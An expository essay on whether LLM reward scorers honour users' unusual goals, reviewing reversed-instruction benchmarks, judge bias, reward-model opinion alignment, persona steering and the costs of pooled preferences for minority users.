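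The case for obedience is probably stronger for a language-model reward than for Milli and colleagues' robot. The robot gets a new order at every step, so it can correct a misreading. The negotiator never sees the user's words, so if the designer or scorer overrides the user's goal during training, the user may find out only when the finished agent accepts 55%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

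AI companies face the same choice with their chatbots, and two have published their rules. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend.

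A user's request overrides most defaults. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a fairly small set of rules that no one can override and a larger set of defaults. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse, but it should refuse to help her make a bomb. The 60% rule looks more like the roast, because both are odd requests that mainly affect the person making them.

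Whether a user's goal can override a default also depends on how instructions are ranked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a September 2025 update that put root rules first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, with guidelines last. A user could therefore override a guideline but not a developer's instruction. The next month's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), aimed to maximize users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible." In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the current document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases.

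Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on how Claude should behave and wants any other training or instruction to fit both its letter and its spirit. A user's goal therefore counts only within the limits the constitution sets.

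These documents govern assistants, not reward functions. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and a researcher training a negotiator can use a judge that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made. But Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and OpenAI intended the first Model Spec as guidance for people working on RLHF, according to *Introducing the Model Spec*. A commercial assistant that serves as a judge may therefore have learned to respect unusual requests. Still, carrying out a request is a different task from scoring another agent against it, and an assistant that does the first well may not do the second well.

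### Follow, default or ask

A designer can weigh these considerations with a short calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user means her stated goal, and the designer assigns a loss of 10 to ignoring a real goal and 50 to obeying a slip. Following the instruction then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50, or 5, and keeping the default has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10, or 9. If asking a question has a loss of 1 and reliably reveals what she meant, asking is better than either.

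Without a question, following is better when the chance that she means it exceeds

cost of obeying a slip / (cost of obeying a slip + cost of ignoring a real goal)

Here that is 50/60, or 83%. Asking is best whenever its expected loss is smaller than that of either alternative. If asking has a loss of 1, this is true for any chance between 10% and 98%.

| Chance she means it | Cost of ignoring a real goal | Cost of obeying a slip | Expected cost of following | Expected cost of default | Best choice if asking costs 1 |
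|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 50 | 5 | 9 | Ask |
| 80% | 10 | 50 | 10 | 8 | Ask |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Follow |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | Follow |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.5 | Default |

Even if she answers wrongly 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking in the first case is 1.7 (1 for the question plus 0.7 for mistakes), which is still far below 5.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule for when a software agent should ask the user a question. The agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its decision, averages over the answers, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no information value if no answer would change what the agent believes, may do or should do. "Are you sure?" is a weak question because a user who mistyped may say yes without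 rereading. Asking "If your partner offers you 55%, should the agent walk away with nothing?" would expose either a mistyped number or a mix-up over whose share the user meant.

People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave about 120 participants requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take various actions. Ratings for asking a clarifying question rose by about 20 points when there were two cabinets instead of one, but didn't rise further with three. Giving mistakes worse consequences added only about 4 points. People may therefore ask too rarely when a mistake would be serious, so designers have reason to do the calculation explicitly.

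How much a question demands of the user depends on the setting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one leaves less for the others. For a language-model reward, one question before training can settle how thousands of episodes are scored, so asking should usually take much less effort than training the wrong agent. Drawing out more detailed preferences is part of conditioning the scorer. The user's answer can't settle whether her goal harms someone else, so that needs a separate check.

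The probability that the user means her stated goal is the hardest number to estimate. If a scorer puts it at 80% when the truth is 90%, and clarification isn't possible, the scorer will keep the default at an expected loss of 9, when following her goal would have had an expected loss of 5. Underestimating this probability can therefore bring back the pull toward typical behavior.

Even a correct estimate of how likely users are to mean what they typed puts people with rare goals at a disadvantage. Suppose one user in 50 wants a 60% minimum, and one in 500 of the others types 60% by mistake. About 91% of the users who type it mean it, so following the request is better than using the default. If only one user in 500 wants that minimum and the error rate stays the same, the figure falls to about 50%. Following the request then has an expected loss of 25, compared with 5 for the default, so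 a designer who can't ask will override all of these users, including those who meant it. Asking has a loss of 1 in both cases, so a designer who can ask doesn't have to know how rare the goal is.

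## Checking whether models can follow instructions that reverse the usual answer

Once a designer decides that a user's goal should be kept, the scorer has to apply it even when its default judgment conflicts with it. The simplest way to test whether a language model can do this is to give it an instruction that makes the usual answer wrong. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so the model's answer shows which rule it followed. The sum 12 + 13 wouldn't work as a test because it is 25 in both bases.

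Bargaining is a less clear test because a judge that approves of taking 50% might interpret the user's request differently, whereas nobody can reasonably read "in base 9" as "in base 10."

Low accuracy on a reversed task doesn't by itself show that a model is pulled toward the usual answer. The model may have made a mistake that fits neither rule, such as answering 71, or it may be unable to add even in base 10. Testers therefore compare each reversed task with its ordinary version. Some tests also offer only two answers, the familiar one and the requested one. Guessing would get half of these right, so a model that scores well below 50% must be favoring the familiar answer.

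Almost all of these tests have models answer questions. Very few have them judge anything, and none trains an agent.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well on and changed a rule in each, keeping the reasoning as similar as they could. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. In a separate check of whether it could count in base 9, GPT-4 gave the correct next number 90% of the time. So a model can restate an unusual rule correctly and still fail to apply it, which is a reason not to trust a scorer merely because it can paraphrase the user's goal.

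GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%) than in base 9. Both are further from base 10 but more common in text, because programmers use them. In a task on guitar and ukulele chords, accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from standard. Accuracy may therefore depend on both how rare a request is and how far it is from the default.

Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt greatly improved accuracy, to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Most of the gain in base 9 came from the first eight sums. In base 11, however, a single example cut accuracy from 56.5% to 25.7%.

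Some of GPT-4's errors were clearly cases of giving the usual answer. When Wu and colleagues asked for code that would draw objects upside down, GPT-4's code often drew them upright. For objects with a normal way up, such as a house, accuracy fell from 93.1% for ordinary drawings to 44.0% for flipped ones. Accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 58.0%, for objects with no normal way up, where orientation couldn't count against the drawing. This suggests that the unusual instruction made the drawings worse in general, as well as more conventional.

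### When larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 submissions. Several of the winning tasks reverse a familiar answer. In Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must choose whether its first digit is 4 or 3. In Memo Trap, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and it chooses between "heavy" and "fonder". In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must end a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly. The organizers tested people on a sample from each of these tasks, and the people agreed with the intended answers every time.

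On Memo Trap, accuracy generally fell as models grew, and GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Training models to be helpful didn't reliably fix this. When models had to copy a sentence without correcting its typo, the decline with size was steeper in two model families that developers had trained further using human ratings.

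Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell as the models got larger and then rose again. They also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, with and without written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

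| Task | 1 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, one example | 540 billion, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 |

A score of 0.1% on a task with two options shows an almost total pull toward the familiar answer, since a model that ignored the question would score about 50%. Increasing model size alone didn't improve scores on that task and kept lowering them on Redefine. Reasoning improved scores on all three tasks, but those scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers graded the model's written answer instead of checking which option it assigned a higher probability.

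### Eight types of reversed instruction

Those early tests mostly gave instructions that conflicted with facts and phrases in the text that models learn to predict. Developers then train models further on example answers to instructions, which also creates habits, such as putting advice in bullet points. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that conflict with these habits. It is named after IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions.

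They listed the conventions that such training answers follow and reversed them to get eight types of instruction. Experts wrote starter questions for each type and kept only those that every reviewer approved. Language models then generated 20 candidates for each combination of type and subject. Software filtered these by length and similarity, and experts checked the rest and wrote a scoring rubric for each question. The finished test has 1,012 questions across 23 subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

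OpenAI's o3-high had the best English score, 75.66 out of 100, and GPT-5-high scored 73.72. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 54.22 in its "thinking" version, which reasons before replying, and 40.28 in the version that replies directly. The English scores by type were as follows:

| Type | What the model has to do | o3-high | GPT-5-high | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, no thinking |
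|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that none of the listed options is right | 56.7 | 60.0 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Include a set number of typos | 88.4 | 83.7 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Leave out the usual explanatory notes | 82.9 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten tips with no list or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
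| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 78.9 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | Solve a classic problem with a trivial twist | 70.6 | 64.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn modification | Follow only the last of several changing requests | 84.6 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a passage that contains a false claim | 82.1 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

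The types aren't equally relevant to someone with an unusual goal. "Get five of these ten questions wrong" states an odd request explicitly, as does "refuse anything under 60%", but question correction contains no such request. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must say how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. Objecting to that question is more like catching a user's mistake than following her goal. Question correction was the hardest type for many models, so a model can have a low overall score but do decently on explicit requests, or have a high overall score but do poorly on them. On deliberately incorrect answers in English, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0 and OpenAI's small o3-mini scored 93.9.

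Doing well on ordinary instructions was a poor predictor of doing well on reversed ones. Qwen3-235B without thinking ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. When the researchers sampled 32 replies to each question and kept the best one, four of the five models tested approached or passed 90, so most of these models seem able to follow the unusual instructions, but not every time. This helps little when a model assigns rewards, because a scorer usually gives one verdict, and picking the best of 32 requires already knowing which is right.

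### What reasoning changes

The two versions of Qwen3-235B differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. But Zhang, Lei and colleagues also tested individual models with thinking on and off, and scores were again higher with it on. A designer who wants a judge to apply an unusual rule should probably let it reason first.

Thinking didn't help with every type, however. In English, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored lower than the direct one on three of the eight. On code without comments and instructional induction, the gap was less than seven points, and the thinking version scored higher on both in Chinese. On question correction, it did far worse in English and also in Chinese (17.0 against 45.2). A reply from Claude 4 Opus suggests why. Asked for the weight of an empty cup, it correctly calculated 75 grams, found that this wasn't an option, and chose 45 grams as "a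 reasonable middle value among the choices." *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle specified that the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without extended reasoning gave that answer, but a reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be infertile only temporarily, and solved the original puzzle instead. A scorer that reasons this way about the 60% rule could wrongly conclude that she must have meant something more sensible.

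In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), 11 models solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured thinking narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Reasoning itself can also become a habit. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), some models kept reasoning in their replies even when told to give only the final answer.

### Results from newer models

Scores on *Inverse IFEval* rose only modestly in the months after the original study, in which o3-high averaged 76.1 across the two languages. The newer scores come from ByteDance Seed, the AI group of the Chinese company ByteDance, which also helped create the test. Its *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its later *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for GPT-5.2 High.

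Small differences between these reports mean little, since GPT-5-high averaged 74.9 in the original study and scored 78.9 in the Seed1.8 comparison. All of these models date from 2025 or the start of 2026. Scores for the stronger models released since then are hard to find, and the gap may well have closed, because the best-of-32 scores were already high.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions where the usual advice fails for an unstated reason. One example is whether to walk to a nearby car wash, when the car has to be there too. Models averaged 40% on that category. But in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which tested four models on the effects of policies, accuracy on the harder, three-way questions was about the same whether the true effect was counterintuitive (69%) or obvious (68.2%). These questions test whether a model expects the right facts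 rather than whether it follows a stated rule, so they are weaker evidence about unusual goals than the reversed instructions are.

A newer kind of test measures each model's default behavior, so researchers don't have to assume that all models have the same habits. *ReFormBench* (2026) records how a model answers a question without formatting instructions, then tests it with instructions to answer differently. It also describes Harness-IF, in which researchers observe what a coding agent does without a rule, then test it on rules that oppose that behavior. This approach suits language-model rewards well because defaults vary so much from one scorer to another.

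### From answering to judging

Judging whether a reply follows an unusual instruction might be much easier than following the instruction, because a scorer only has to recognize the unusual behavior. For example, a model asked to write ten tips without a list has to avoid its usual format throughout the reply, while a model judging that reply can look for bullets and line breaks and give one verdict.

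One of Wu and colleagues' tasks allows a rough comparison between applying a changed rule and judging by it. In the card game SET, three cards form a valid set if each attribute, such as color or number, is the same on all of them or different on all of them. The researchers changed the rule for number so that exactly two cards had to match. GPT-4 found the card that completed a set 100% of the time under the normal rule, but only 61% of the time under the new one. It correctly judged whether three given cards formed a valid set 96% of the time under the new rule. Judging is easier because it requires no search and random guessing is right half the time, but GPT-4 could clearly judge by a rule that it often failed to apply when choosing a card.

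In chess, by contrast, GPT-4 judged whether a four-move opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy on a normal board. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing, although GPT-4 could correctly give those pieces' new positions. Applying the changed SET rule requires checking three cards once, while the changed chess position affects every later move. Checking whether an agent followed "Refuse anything under 60%" is like the SET question, because the judge makes a single comparison. Judging whether an agent was "stubborn" over a long negotiation is more like the chess question.

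A judge's own beliefs can also affect its verdicts. In a logic task, Wu and colleagues asked models whether a set of statements implied a conclusion. The models were right more often when they believed a valid conclusion was true or an invalid one was false. A judge that rates 55% as a good deal could approve of accepting it for the same reason.

*Inverse IFEval* also used language models to judge all the replies. The first version of the judge matched human experts' verdicts 88% of the time. Accuracy reached 98% only after the researchers chose the best judge model for each instruction type, adjusted the prompt layout for each, and added detailed scoring explanations and examples. So judges can apply unconventional criteria very accurately, but this one had expert rubrics for every question and human verdicts to tune against, which a user with a private goal doesn't have.

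Those figures also don't measure the direction of the errors, which could matter more than their total for an unusual goal. Suppose offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a judge approves of accepting anything from 48% up. It disagrees with the 60% rule on 12 offers in 100, so its accuracy is 88%. An agent trained on its verdicts would accept 48% every time. If the judge were 98% accurate and made the same kind of error, the agent would accept 58%. But if the 12% of errors were spread randomly across all offers, the agent could still learn the right rule.

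Even for ordinary instructions, judges seem to be worse at spotting violations than at confirming compliance. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) measures both with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases a judge catches with the share of its calls that are correct. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 on requirements that a reply had met and 0.68 on those it had broken. People scored 0.92 and 0.74. The scorer for the 60% negotiator mainly has to catch a violation, which is the negotiator taking 55%.

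Few studies directly test judges with inverted criteria. Kwon and colleagues had GPT-3 judge simple two-player games with the outcomes scrambled, and the RMGAP benchmark tests reward models on differing preferences. The closest match is *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which gave judges five yes-or-no criteria and a rule that forbids the usual way of combining them. A judge could name a winner only if one answer did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer did better on at least one criterion, the judge had to decline to choose.

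In 577 cases, judges still picked a winner that the rule didn't support, and picked the same one regardless of the order of the answers. All 577 picks favored the answer that met more criteria, which is the shortcut that the rule banned. These one-sided errors show a pull toward the usual habit in models that score answers, rather than in models that answer questions. Better reasoning made judges follow the rule more often.

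This habit would hurt the user with the 60% rule. One negotiator might be polite, brief, clear and quick but accept 55%, while another is none of these things but refuses 55%. Under the strict rule, the judge should decline to choose. A judge that counts criteria would pick the negotiator that accepts, by four criteria to one.

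## Finding whose preferences fill the gaps and who pays for it

The instruction "Refuse anything under 60%" leaves much of a negotiating agent's behavior unspecified, including whether it should explain a refusal, apologize for it, bluff about other offers or keep talking after three rejected splits. A judge that applies the user's threshold perfectly still has to score these behaviors by someone's preferences, and the user loses nothing if those happen to match her own.

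### Whose opinions reward models favor

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with people's own answers. All seven had done well on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The answers came from OpinionQA and PRISM. OpinionQA has 493 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans and covers 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. PRISM contains conversations in which people from many backgrounds gave feedback on chatbots.

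A reward model scores text and doesn't fill in surveys, so Elle paired each question with each possible answer and had the model score every pair. A formula called softmax then turned the scores into percentages:

share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to several. Suppose a question asks for the lowest share of the money a person would accept, and a reward model scores the three possible answers, 30%, 45% and 60%, at 2, 1 and 0. The formula assigns them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

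The next step compares these percentages with a group's real answers. For answers that have a natural order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to match the other. Alignment is then

1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

averaged over all questions. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible one. In the example, a group that splits 60/30/10 has an alignment of 0.96 with the model, and a group that splits 20/30/50 has 0.56. For answers without an order, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the percentages answer by answer.

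Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. But different models tended to match the same groups better than others. Elle measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.67. It was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much lower for ethnic groups (0.3) and citizenship (0.05). A user whose income group was matched poorly by one of these models would probably not have gained much by switching to another.

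The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The favored groups weren't simply the largest or most powerful ones, so a designer can't tell whom a scorer favors from who is in the majority.

Both the alignment figures and the rankings have a weakness, because they depend on how far apart a model's scores are as well as on their order. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the same answer on top but lowers alignment with the 60/30/10 group from 0.96 to 0.82. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so part of the gap between Beaver and Pythia 7B may not reflect a difference in opinions. A model with no opinion, scoring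 every answer equally, would have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 40/30/30 but only 0.65 with one that splits 80/10/10. Models with weak opinions would therefore all appear to favor groups whose members disagree with each other, which could partly explain why people with extreme political views ranked low.

The models are also old, since Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The same study's stereotype tests gave less consistent results. On questions about who was likely to have done something, some models preferred the stereotyped answer and others preferred "unknown". *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found similarly inconsistent results for gender. Some reward models favored men, others favored women, and a model's benchmark rank didn't predict which.

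### Telling a model who the user is

If a scorer's defaults reflect other people's preferences, an obvious remedy is to describe the user in the prompt. Elle tested this in a third experiment, with prompts for 180 groups. Some prompts contained a short first-person biography, some told the model to answer as a member of the group, and some included a survey question about the group's defining trait with the answer filled in. If this worked, a model's scores would move toward the opinions of the group in the prompt.

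Adding a description of a group to the prompt changed the rewards only slightly. The effect sizes were between 0.064 and 0.148, which is small by the usual standards, and most models matched the groups better without the description. Elle found no evidence that prompting reliably steers rewards toward a group. The descriptions also made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

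These prompts specified a group rather than a goal, so a reward model that is unaffected by "I was born as a female" might still respond to "refuse anything under 60%". But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a line about the user's background will make such a model fill the gaps as she would.

Models that write text respond to personas much more than these reward models did, but early ones responded unevenly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) built personas that each combined a demographic trait with an opinion. They called a persona incongruous if the opinion was less common among people with that trait in Pew's surveys, as with a political liberal who wants higher military spending. Seven models, versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or Tulu 2, wrote statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged which side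 each statement supported. On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less likely to express the requested opinion when the persona was incongruous. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the requested opinion.

| Topic | Opinion alone | With a trait that fits it | With a trait that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
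| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

A trait that didn't fit the opinion made the models worse at expressing it, even though the prompt stated the opinion outright, while a trait that fitted made almost no difference. This pull toward what is typical of a group affects many people. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

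The result is mainly historical, since far stronger models have replaced all seven. Even at the time, GPT-3.5 showed no such gap on gender, though it fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics. The models also wrote statements rather than scoring them. Still, a designer who tells a judge that the 60% rule comes from "a retired schoolteacher" has added a stereotype about how retired schoolteachers bargain, and should have a reason for including that description.

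Newer work suggests that designers should test each model and each prompt separately. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far a model's preference between two answers shifted. They tested seven families of small open models, each before and after training to follow instructions. For each family, they estimated how much that training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then used the pattern to predict another family's behavior. In 40 of 42 cases, these predictions were worse than those made by assuming that training had changed every attribute's effect by the same factor. The patterns also predicted less well when the researchers reworded the prompts.

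In models without instruction training, a trait inserted into a full personal profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own, although Zhou and colleagues warn that effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation. If scorers behave the same way, one line about a rare preference could have little effect on the score when the rest of the page describes the user's job, family and hobbies.

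A model that reacts more strongly to personas isn't necessarily more accurate. In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the version that reacted more strongly matched real survey answers less well. Correcting its overconfidence removed nearly all of this disadvantage, but that correction can't fix mistakes about which group is more likely to hold an opinion. In a separate set of surveys, the models identified the right group only 57% to 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time.

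### Defaults across languages and cultures

Taste in writing is another gap that a scorer has to fill. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of creative texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Its creators removed texts with errors, avoided pairs that differed greatly in length, and had trained annotators rate the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. Because neither text in a pair is wrong, a scorer has to match the annotators' taste to pick the one they rated higher.

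Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Twelve of them were more accurate in English than in Chinese, by 1.4 to 13.1 points. The two exceptions, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B, come from Chinese companies, but so do six ByteDance judges that did better in English. The Chinese pairs don't look harder, since the typical gap in annotators' ratings was larger for them. Results for reward models were more mixed. The best one, which writes out its reasoning before it scores, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while another was almost equally accurate in both. The researchers see no consistent pattern across all the scorers and suspect that imbalances in each model's training data explain the differences.

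A judge that is less accurate in Chinese may be applying English-speaking readers' taste to Chinese texts, or it may just be worse at judging Chinese. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating these explanations. Its test covers ten cultures, each in its own language, and the scorer has to choose the one suitable reply out of four. The researchers produced the other three by giving language models references from the wrong culture.

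The best scorer, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions about values were the hardest. Scorers did better, and more consistently, in languages with more available text, but they didn't always do best in English. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% in German and 71.5% in English. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit cultural label, than on the relevant custom. A reply that mentions Japan could therefore get credit even if it gets Japanese manners wrong.

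General reward models can do worse than random choice when a situation only hints at the custom. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had seven of these models choose the best of 16 replies to questions from CultureForest, a test of behavior in everyday social situations. Each model's choices averaged between 54.5 and 56.2, compared with 56.9 for replies chosen at random, and every model chose less suitable replies from 16 options than from eight. The differences are small, and most of the models slightly beat random choice on another cultural test from the same researchers. On CultureForest, a small reward model that the researchers trained on cultural judgments reached 60.2.

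### What pooling costs people with rare preferences

These defaults come partly from training on many people's pooled choices. In a 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea argues against this practice because it serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, much as it learned to prefer the even split when 70% of annotators did. Gârbacea adds that the problem compounds because someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once.

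Suppose 30% of people disagree with the majority on each of three unrelated matters. Only 34% of people (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) then agree with the majority on all three, and about 3% disagree on all three. With ten such matters, fewer than 3% agree with the majority on all of them. In this example, nearly everyone loses something from pooling and a few people lose a lot. Real preferences tend to be correlated, which would raise both the share of people who agree with the majority on everything and the share who disagree on everything.

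Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it concerns rankings and reward models produce graded scores. This leaves the more modest point that any way of pooling preferences involves choosing whose preferences count for more.

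In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a standard reward model loses on users with uncommon preferences. They arranged two datasets so that 15% of users had such preferences, trained the model on everyone's comparisons, and checked how often it predicted each user's choice. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | All users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
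| PersonalLLM | 83.2 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| DSP | 71.7 | 78.8 | 31.5 |

On PersonalLLM, the model did little better than guessing for one user in seven, which the average does not show. On DSP, the model did worse than guessing for minority users. In more than two-thirds of comparisons, it ranked the reply the user had turned down above the one they had chosen. It was therefore applying other people's preferences to these users, not just making random errors.

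This loss was measured in reward models, but its size depends on how the datasets were built. In DSP, each user has one of five preference types, and the share of users with each type is fixed. Real people's preferences probably overlap more. The standard reward model also had no information about who was choosing. Several personalized reward models had that information and still served the minority worse, so conditioning on the user doesn't automatically close the gap.

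Accuracy is not always lower for users in small groups. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalized reward model tested on PRISM, whose participants are real people. The researchers sorted users into a few large groups and many small ones. Accuracy was 65.32% over all comparisons and 65.21% when every group counted equally. The model was therefore about as accurate for people in small groups as for everyone else, though it was not very accurate for anyone.

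### The best case for pooling

People share many of the preferences they leave unstated. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on criteria taken from individual users' stated needs. Models given no information about the user still chose the right reply 70% to 75% of the time, because many personal wishes overlap with general ones, such as clear structure and usable advice. With the user's criteria, accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Guessing gives 50%, so general preferences supplied roughly half of the possible improvement over chance.

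The woman with the 60% rule presumably wants her negotiator to add correctly, write intelligible sentences and stop bargaining once the deal is done. She shouldn't have to state any of this, but she would have to if the scorer had no defaults. A pooled default also requires no data from her.

Tailoring a model to minority users can hurt more people than it helps. Zhao and colleagues took a model trained on everyone's comparisons and trained it further on only the minority's. On PersonalLLM, minority accuracy rose from 70.3% to 86.7%, but majority accuracy fell from 89.3% to 74.5%. Because the majority makes up 85% of users, average accuracy dropped by about ten points. Training a separate model for each group would avoid this, but only if the designer knew which group each user belonged to. Their proposed method, however, produced a single model that raised minority accuracy by about five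 points on each dataset without lowering the majority's.

Gârbacea considers some objections that are more about society than accuracy. If every user has a different scorer, auditors have no shared standard to check against. Detailed profiles also make it easier to manipulate people, and preferences may shift too much from day to day to be worth learning. In response, Gârbacea proposes letting style, tone and level of detail vary by user while keeping factual accuracy and protection of other people the same for everyone.

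I would expect this division to suit a language-model reward well.

The user's own words determine the 60% threshold, a fixed rule can forbid lying to the partner, and pooled preferences can guide spelling and arithmetic. Pooling then does harm when the user hasn't mentioned a matter, such as how blunt a refusal should be, and her preference differs from most people's.

### What experts lose

An expert may want the same outcome as everyone else but know a better way to reach it, so we should first check how closely LLM judges agree with specialists. Medicine has the most evidence on this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting information from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Agreement between physicians on the harder tasks is only 0.57 to 0.73, so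 some judges agree with a physician about as closely as another physician would. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which covers 134 studies, also finds moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings.

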